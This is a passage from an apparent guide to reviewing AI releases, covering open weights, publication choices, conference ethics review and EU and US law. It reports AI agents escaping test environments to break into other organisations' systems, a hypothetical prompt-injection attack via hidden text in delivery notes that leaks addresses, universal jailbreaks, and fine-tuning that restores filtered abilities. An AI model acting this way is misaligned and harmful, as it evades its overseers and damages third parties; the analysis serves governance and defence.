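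Usage policies have another weakness with open weights. About 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences, which generally allow use for any purpose. A list of forbidden uses attached to such a licence may contradict it. Even when the two are consistent, the developer will seldom know that someone has broken the terms.

A closed model's system card describes a product that the provider controls. A document for open weights has to help people who will control the model themselves, so it should include:

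- the attacker the developer imagined, with a budget and level of skill
- what the model could do after fine-tuning, compared with both a fixed and a current baseline
- what the developer filtered from the training data, in enough detail to judge the effect
- which protections a business must add, and which tests to repeat after fine-tuning

OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss cover a fair amount of this list. The company chose the title "model card" over "system card" because other people would build the systems and make their own safety decisions. That is accurate, but it leaves small developers with safety work that a closed provider would have done. Some outside help is available, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

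### The case for publishing weights

The shop would gain a lot from an open model. It could keep its customers' messages to itself, and nobody could withdraw or change the model without its consent. It would not have lost its assistant when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and it would not have to retest the assistant after each provider update.

Open models can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the two open models did not always get as far. Lower prices help attackers, but they also let poorer organisations use AI, and competition from open models gives closed providers a reason to charge less. A clinic with strict privacy rules could run gpt-oss-120b locally, and the model scored 57.6 on OpenAI's test of realistic medical conversations, close to o3's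 59.8.

Some safety research requires access to weights, because researchers have to look inside a model or retrain it. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open models for part of its research. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent scientists study a model close to the best available. Closed models can also have faults that their owners miss. The Next Web reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which testers at the non-profit FAR.AI discovered, though the companies could still repair those models.

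Defenders have used open models in emergencies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue seems right about organisations like Hugging Face, which has expert engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, and Papadatos seems right about most hospitals, which lack such engineers.

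The economic evidence is less direct. Özcan and colleagues infer the likely benefits of open models from studies of open-source software and open science, and admit that research on advanced open models is limited. They favor tiered release, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe enough and restricted access for the rest.

MacCarthy also opposes banning open models, but argues that they should go through the same government risk review as closed ones, which the American programme apparently does not require. He answers the objection that users can remove safeguards by noting that this is sometimes possible with closed models too. That reply is rather weak, because removing them from a closed model is usually harder and the provider may notice. A better reply is that a review can be worthwhile even if no safeguard survives, because its most important result is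 the decision whether to publish.

He is more persuasive about what could be done after a bad decision. Most people get weights from a few large websites and run the biggest models on rented cloud computers, and governments can regulate both. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Removing it from the main services would make it harder to use, but would do little to limit the use of a much smaller model like gpt-oss-20b.

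Some benefits of openness also do not require publishing the weights to everyone. A developer worried about a model's hacking ability could give the weights only to approved researchers and security teams, accepting some risk of a leak. Local control and competition are harder to preserve this way, because a small shop is unlikely to be approved. Those benefits are strong reasons to publish models that remain fairly harmless after worst-case fine-tuning, and the shop's delivery assistant does not need hacking ability.

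## Reviewing a research paper and the material published with it

Weights are often released with a paper, code and data. A reviewer should consider each part separately, because a team can publish some parts and withhold the rest.

### What a research release contains

Suppose a university team discovers that text hidden in delivery notes can make shopping assistants reveal customers' addresses. The team tests the attack on the furniture shop's assistant, with the shop's permission, and plans to publish the work.

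| Part | In this example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | How often the attack worked | Criminals learn that it is worth trying |
| Method | How the team worded the hidden text | A skilled reader can repeat the attack |
| Code | A program that writes and sends the text | People without the skill can attack too |
| Data | Real customers' messages | Strangers can identify the customers |
| Demonstration | A website where anyone can try the attack | Visitors misuse it or believe false answers |
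| Weights | A model trained to write such attacks | Anyone can keep it, run it and improve it |

The findings are usually the safest part to publish and the most useful to defenders. The shop needs to know how often the attack works, and it can learn that without a ready-made program for carrying it out.

Some researchers already divide their work this way. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can manipulate AI search results by posting material online, but withholds the templates for writing the posts. The researchers reasoned that manipulators can already buy this knowledge, while defenders lack the measurements. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) reports attacks that remove the hidden marks identifying AI-generated content. The researchers withheld the most effective settings until the marks' designers had time to respond,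 and provided an archive for reproducing the main results.

### Five checks and what each one misses

| Check | What it examines | Who can refuse | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Harm to people in the study or in its data | The board | What outsiders do with the results |
| Company publication review | Safety, legal risk, trade secrets and reputation | Managers | The public's interest in unflattering results |
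| Conference review | Scientific merit, plus ethics if someone raises a concern | Program chairs | Material that is already online |
| Journal review | Evidence, and access to data and code | Editors | Whether the released files are safe to use |
| Hosting site's rules | Banned content, often after a complaint | The site's staff | Whether the claims are true, and copies already made |

A university board would check how the team obtained the customers' messages and whether it protected their privacy. It would probably not ask whether burglars could use the attack, because under American federal rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge.

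Some researchers have no access to an ethics review board. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) explains that the conference did not require board approval that year because access to boards varies so much between countries. Under the conference's current rules, authors should follow their institution's process or, if there is none, an informal equivalent such as a review by colleagues.

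Hosting sites are last in the table, but they often receive a paper and its weights first, because researchers can post them before any conference or journal reviews them. In 2022 the hosting site Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

### How conferences handle ethical concerns

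The handbook of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal (NeurIPS, 2026). It tells authors to add safeguards when they release a model with a high risk of misuse, and to provide enough information for others to repeat their results. A team with a dangerous model may find it hard to do both.

Authors fill in a checklist on ethics, harms and safeguards, but their answers can be brief. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to check whether research is reproducible, justifies its ethics answer in one sentence, saying that the team had reviewed and followed the code of ethics.

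If a technical reviewer or area chair flags a concern, ethics reviewers advise on the harms and suggest remedies. They can't reject the paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers set a main review period of two weeks and a limit of five papers per reviewer. It describes such rejections as rare, and says that authors whose papers were rejected in the past were invited to revise and resubmit.

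NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged only 502 of 13,321 submissions that year, or 3.77%. They flagged 76 of the 12,345 main-track papers, about 0.6%, for harmful applications or impact, the category closest to misuse.

Even fewer flags put a paper's acceptance at risk. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021. In 2022 the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers about datasets and benchmarks, and considered four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance to the track chairs, who made the final decisions. Many flags were mistaken. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers.

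ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which cover papers on language technology, require reviewers to justify each flag. The companion *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as a risk of harm outside the field's current norms. Under this definition, a practice can pass review once enough researchers have adopted it. Judging open weights only by marginal risk has the same weakness.

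The best evidence on the effect of flags comes from ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions. The study then followed 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. In 83% of cases, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that caused the concern. Almost half of the papers had no relevant changes, and about a third had changed mainly in wording.

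Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. The study could not count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and some of the ignored flags were probably mistaken. Even so, 83% is too high for a conference to assume that a flag will make the research safer. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that ethics review start before the experiments are finished.

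### Why peer review seldom covers safety

Peer reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. If the university team claims that its attack works on 40% of shopping assistants, a reviewer can check the sample, the comparison and the statistics. Whether the team should publish its attack program depends on who might use it, what they could already do without it and how quickly shops could respond. The paper may contain little evidence on these questions, and a reviewer who is an expert in machine learning may know little about burglary or viruses.

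NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary material, which is where authors put code and data, so a reviewer can do the job properly without looking at the code or running the model. The upload limit is 100 megabytes, too small for most language models, although authors can link to files elsewhere.

A true claim about a dangerous model can increase the danger, because stronger evidence that an attack works makes the paper more useful to an attacker. Acceptance at a good conference is evidence that the research is sound, but the furniture shop should not treat it as approval to use the model that came with the paper.

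### Galactica and the public demonstration

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources. The company published a paper and the weights, and opened a website where anyone could ask the model to summarise research or write an encyclopedia article. Users showed that Galactica could produce fluent nonsense in a scientific style, including an article about the history of bears in space. Meta closed the website after three days.

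Even if all the paper's benchmark results were correct, the website could still have been a mistake. A benchmark measures how often a model answers set questions correctly, but visitors to the website asked their own questions and often couldn't tell a real reference from an invented one. Meta had warned that the model could make things up, but it also promoted it as a tool for organising scientific knowledge, which encouraged people to trust it.

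Meta withdrew the demonstration but left the weights online. This made some sense, because running the largest version took skill and expensive hardware, while anybody could use the website. Even a demonstration meant for research needs the kind of product review the furniture shop would carry out. A trial with a few hundred scientists would probably have exposed the problem with much less damage to Meta's reputation.

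### LLaMA and research-only licences

A *research-only licence* lets people use a model for research but not in a business. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights under such a licence to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, so anyone could download them through a file-sharing network.

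Meta asked websites to remove copies of the leaked LLaMA models but could not recover them all. Within weeks, Stanford researchers had turned the smallest model into a chatbot for less than $600. They had a legitimate research purpose, but their work also showed how cheaply others could adapt the leaked model.

A research-only licence mostly restrains people who have something to lose by breaking it. The furniture shop would have had to avoid LLaMA because the shop could be identified and sued, while a scammer could ignore the terms. Such licences therefore protect a developer's commercial interests better than they protect the public, though they still give the developer grounds for demanding that a website remove copies.

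Vetted researchers can still leak a model's weights, so a developer that gives the weights to hundreds of people should review the model as though the weights were going to be public. Meta soon stopped limiting access to vetted researchers and released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it.

### AlphaFold 3 and the journal

In May 2024 the journal Nature published a paper by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. The companies offered a website for making predictions but did not release the code or weights.

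In an open letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), scientists objected that Nature had published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. The AlphaFold 3 website allowed only ten predictions a day and could not handle new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, had told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that Nature did not let him review the revised paper, although he tried several times to contact the journal.

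Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal makes exceptions to its policy on sharing code, and mentioned biosecurity as one consideration. Biosecurity could justify some restrictions. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the website refused to make predictions for certain viral proteins. That refusal looks like a safety measure, but the wider restrictions look more commercial. According to a Nature news report quoted by Human Progress, the company wanted to balance research access against its commercial interests, and Isomorphic was using the model to discover drugs.

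After the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Anyone could then use the code non-commercially, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. The journal could have required similar access before publication, when it had the most influence. A critic writing in Undark suggested that the paper should have been a preprint until the code was ready. That would have been more honest about how much outsiders could check.

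Withholding the model also did not stop others from catching up. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy, in four months.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new DNA sequences. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (February 2025) announced that the team was publishing the weights, code and training data. It also said the team had ensured that the model would not give productive answers about those viruses.

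Nature published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* in March 2026, more than a year after the weights became public. The journal's reviewers could ask for better evidence about the safeguard, but they could no longer prevent the release.

By then Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) had tested Evo 2's safeguard with a form of worst-case fine-tuning. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, they found that further training partly restored the missing ability. On one task, the fine-tuned model did only slightly better than chance and clearly worse than an existing specialised tool. One member of the team had also worked on Evo 2's safety measures, so the test was not fully independent.

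*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reached a similar conclusion and found that some relevant knowledge had survived the filtering. It judged the model's predictions too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) then reported that an AI engineer with no background in biology had largely repeated the first result with help from a coding agent.

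Arc's claim was therefore true, at most, of the model as released. Removing the data was still worthwhile because it made misuse harder. Righetti and colleagues think the risk is low because better public models exist for some of the same tasks, but the safeguard would be much less adequate for a stronger model. Scientists have already used related models to design viruses that attack bacteria, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This could lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections, but it also shows that such models can now design complete, working viruses, although very simple ones.

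Evo 2's developers did more than most. Righetti and colleagues report that fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases came with biosecurity tests. Other teams judge the risk themselves. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes a model trained on viruses, including human pathogens, and argues that the risk is low because the model analyses sequences and does not write new ones. The argument is plausible, but someone outside the team that wants to publish should also assess it.

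### When companies hold back papers

Companies can stop a paper before any outsider knows it exists. In April 2025 the Financial Times cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists in reporting that the company had made publishing harder. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

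Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. Safety may be a reason to delay details of a flaw in a rival's product until the rival has fixed it, but it is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding a poor benchmark score. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom had left the company, so outsiders can't tell how common such decisions were.

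Secrecy can serve both safety and commercial motives, as with Anthropic's redactions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Companies are entitled to keep trade secrets but should not expect the public to treat them as a safety measure.

Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, suggest how to tell the motives apart. They accept temporary secrecy if the developer names the dangerous ability, gives defenders and independent auditors access, sets conditions for ending the delay, and later reports what changed. They warn that otherwise the delay can become a "moat" against competitors. DeepMind's embargo, as reported, does badly on this test because it lasted a fixed time and nobody described any defensive work for that period.

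### The dispute over withholding results

The case for withholding a harmful method is that it cannot be recalled once published, and a few readers may do great damage with it. Most scientists can learn the main result without the exact method. For these reasons, Black and colleagues left out some methods and withheld their code, which other researchers can request.

One objection is that science depends on people repeating each other's work. If only the authors can run an experiment, a mistake may go uncorrected for years, and a company can make a claim that nobody can disprove. Secrecy about failures especially harms safety research. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, which leaves policymakers with a poor understanding of what AI can't do. NeurIPS now accepts negative results as a type of paper, though it sets a high bar for them.

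Defenders also need the details. A company can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard of, and customers may never learn that a safeguard is weak. The tests of Evo 2 are useful because other developers might otherwise have relied on the same filtering for a more dangerous model.

Much of the disagreement depends on how hard the withheld part is to recreate and whether defenders can use the delay. Black's team withheld its dataset, but the engineer in the later experiment managed without it. Withholding probably achieves more when the withheld part took years of laboratory work to produce. A software company can often fix a flaw within the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow. Righetti and colleagues offered AI companies and government institutes a similar delay before publishing. In biology, a new test or vaccine may take much longer to develop, so a delay of that length could end before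 it has helped anybody.

For some research, deciding whether to publish comes too late, because a dangerous result can be stolen or leaked even if the team never publishes it. The biosecurity researchers Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke argued that nobody should use such training data to generate genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

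The team that attacked the shopping assistants has an easier choice. It can tell the affected companies, give them time to fix the flaw, and then publish the findings and enough of the method for others to check them. It should keep the customers' messages private and give the attack program only to researchers who need it to test defences.

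## Working out what the law requires for each kind of release

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary. The law adds duties that depend on how much computing power went into the model, how large the developer is and how it releases the model.

The table covers an American developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whose new model took more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. The developer can sell access through a paid interface, publish the weights, publish a paper but withhold the model, or let only its own staff use it. For each choice, the table shows what is required under EU law, US federal law, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

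| Release | EU AI Act | The three states | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Documents, plus safety duties | A public report at launch | Voluntary early access; export controls, on a doubtful legal basis |
| Open weights | The same | The same | Voluntary early access; export controls probably don't apply after publication |
| Paper alone | Nothing | No report, but no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Nothing under the June 2026 order |
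| Internal use | The same as a sale if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights | Regular risk summaries to the state | Voluntary early access; export rules may cover foreign staff who handle the weights |

Almost none of this applies to the furniture shop. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models fall outside New York's definition of a frontier developer. In Europe, the shop would take on a model provider's duties only if it fine-tuned the model with more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. It may still have other duties as the maker of an AI product.

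### When a model reaches the European market

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. As a rough guide, these took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A provider's duties begin when it *places the model on the market*, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this includes offering the model through paid interfaces, downloads, cloud services and apps that contain it. Selling access and publishing weights therefore both place a model on the market, even though the developer keeps far more control when it sells access. Publishing only a paper does not, because nobody outside the company receives the model.

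The Commission also considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it internally in a process that is essential to a service it offers others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would probably meet this test, but one whose engineers were only trying the model out probably would not. The Commission's interpretation isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

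A provider must keep technical documents for the authorities, give other documents to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. The documents for companies that build on the model give the furniture shop information about the model's limits that it might otherwise have had to ask for. The provider can't avoid its duties by leaving the European launch to an integrator. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that the original developer stays responsible unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market.

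### Exemptions for research and open models

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A university's experimental model can fall under either exclusion. A company can't get an exemption just by calling a release "research", because weights that any business can download and use aren't solely for scientific research.

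Under a separate exemption, developers of open models do not have to prepare the two sets of documents or appoint a European representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify, the developer must license the model so that people can use, modify and share it without paying, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information about use. Meta's research-only licence for LLaMA would not have qualified.

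The developer loses the open-model exemption if its model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The model in our example took at least ten times that many. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model isn't among the most capable, and the extra duties don't apply if the Commission agrees.

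Those duties are to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and the machines it runs on. Ending the exemption at this point makes sense, because the Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models, and transparency doesn't stop anyone from misusing a dangerous one. The security duty fits open weights badly, though, because guarding a file that anyone can download achieves little.

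### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

A provider can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice or by persuading the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

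That grace period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their yearly sales. According to The Next Web, the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a shop that rents an older model may have to wait for the model's documents.

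None of this amounts to approval in advance. The developer makes the release decision, and the Commission can investigate and punish it afterwards.

### Tests that reach other people's systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Some lawyers replied that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

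There is a reasonable case that the EU AI Act does not cover models before release. Article 2 excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research, development or prototyping. On this reading, a developer whose unreleased agent hacks a third party has not violated the Act, though it may have broken other laws.

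Article 2's exception for testing "in real world conditions" probably doesn't cover an agent that gets out of a simulation by accident, even if it hacks a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

A better argument for the Commission is that the exclusion for testing ends when a model reaches the market, so it should not protect tests of a model that Europeans could already use. The Commission also holds that providers must deal with systemic risks arising from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the timing argument succeeds, the Act would cover tests of released models but perhaps not of unreleased ones. That would leave a serious gap, because before release a developer knows least about a model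 and may have the fewest safeguards in place.

Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that officials were still assessing the companies' answers and could open the investigations that month. The companies could challenge any resulting fine in court, so a firm answer about the exemption may take years.

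### What three American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in March, closely follows SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that Illinois borrowed many of its law's core duties from the California and New York laws.

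The texts are nearly identical in places. They are available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. All three cover models above 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. To *deploy* a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers both paid interfaces and open weights.

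| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that isn't deployment | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | The same | Also mainly to research it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | The same as New York |
| Filing a disclosure statement | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
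| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at New York institutions | None |

By launch day, the developer must publish a *transparency report* that gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after launch, which would now break California's law if the model was above the threshold.

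A *catastrophic risk* is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The reports therefore don't have to cover any of the furniture shop's concerns.

The high bar also limits incident reporting. A *critical safety incident* involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into another company's servers would probably not qualify if it hurt no one and didn't deceive its developer. New York's strict 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply to most incidents that companies deal with.

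Publishing only a paper doesn't require a transparency report. But all three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to launch documents, so it should also cover claims in a paper.

### Internal use and the developer's own rules

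Even if a large developer only uses a model internally, it must publish a framework explaining how it manages the risks of that use. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public won't see these summaries, because the laws exempt them from public records requests. In New York and Illinois, the developer can't develop or operate such a model without a disclosure statement on file. The statement lists owners and contacts, which help officials find the company but not judge the model.

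All three laws require a large developer to follow its own framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the developer still chooses what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

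OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out its legal duties, and OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those duties. So even if OpenAI didn't follow the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt work on GPT-6 Astra, it may not have broken California's law.

The Illinois audit should help with enforcement. The auditor can read unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and must get the same fee whatever the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. But the auditor checks whether the developer met the legal requirements and followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

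### Universities and research access

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York exempts academic institutions and California does not. This makes little difference now because very few universities could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The California and New York laws also don't cover a university that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must have used that much computing power itself. The Illinois definition is less explicit but probably has the same effect.

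New York's exemption is also narrow. It covers only academic research by accredited institutions in the state. A Stanford laboratory could not rely on it if its model operated in New York, and neither could a company that New York professors set up to sell their model.

The extra word "researching" in Illinois may matter more to companies. Suppose a developer gives its model's weights to approved laboratories. A team that studies how the model works internally is clearly researching it, but not obviously evaluating it, so the developer can rely on the exemption more safely in Illinois than in California. A team that uses the model to study proteins is only using it, so the developer has deployed the model in all three states. Publishing the weights for everyone also counts as deployment in all three, even if the developer calls it a research release.

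### The federal order on early access

No federal statute requires developers to have their models reviewed before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review. Under the order, agencies were to create a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

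Under the order, developers can ask whether a model qualifies while they are still building it. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not distinguish between paid interfaces and open weights. It deals only with cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

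The details of the Trump administration's AI framework remain secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the official gave no information about its contents. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, added that the framework invites companies to take part in cybersecurity assessments before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. A developer that hasn't joined can't find out from public documents how capable a model must be to qualify, or whether officials treat open weights differently.

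The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but there is much less reason to keep a hospital or a power company from knowing what it must do to become a trusted partner.

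### Using export controls to withdraw a model

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much stronger measure. It told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce had the authority for its letter. One rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Whether answering a prompt exports anything is a harder question. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only text, not the weights or code, and Commerce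 had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

The rules fit a private transfer of weights, or a foreign employee's access to them, much better than they fit a paid interface, because someone with the weights has the technology itself. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, which would probably protect open weights after publication. The government's legal position is therefore probably weakest for open releases, which developers cannot reverse.

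A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June in the limited preview that the government had requested, and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

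The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration in effect licenses AI models, because it now decides what standards a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public gets it. The centre is liberal, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argues that the request to OpenAI answered the question of whether the government had singled out Anthropic.

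However, the order expressly states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit, so OpenAI was at least formally free to refuse. An analysis in Just Security argues that the order could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

This is probably right about the law, but companies must also consider what happens before a court rules. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales on a doubtful legal theory, and OpenAI received its request while that was happening. A company in that position may well comply with an order it expects to beat in court. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes June and July. It is harder to know whether the term still fits in December, because two cases are limited evidence and the framework is secret.

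Ordinary licensing would in some ways be better for developers, since it usually comes with a published standard and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress would also let the executive restrict a model temporarily, if Congress required disclosure and court review. It fears that officials could otherwise secretly favour the president's allies, for example by giving one political party early access before an election. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says a mandatory system would need the order's test of dangerous ability in any case.

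The government's informal power also depends on who holds the weights. It could get Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, but it has no such power over a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. RANE warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese developers win customers abroad.

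## Judging whether a review did its job

It is fairer to judge a review by what the reviewers could have found out, and what they did with what they knew, than by whether harm followed the launch. Even careful reviewers miss things, and a launch without harm may just have been lucky. A review can fail in five main ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

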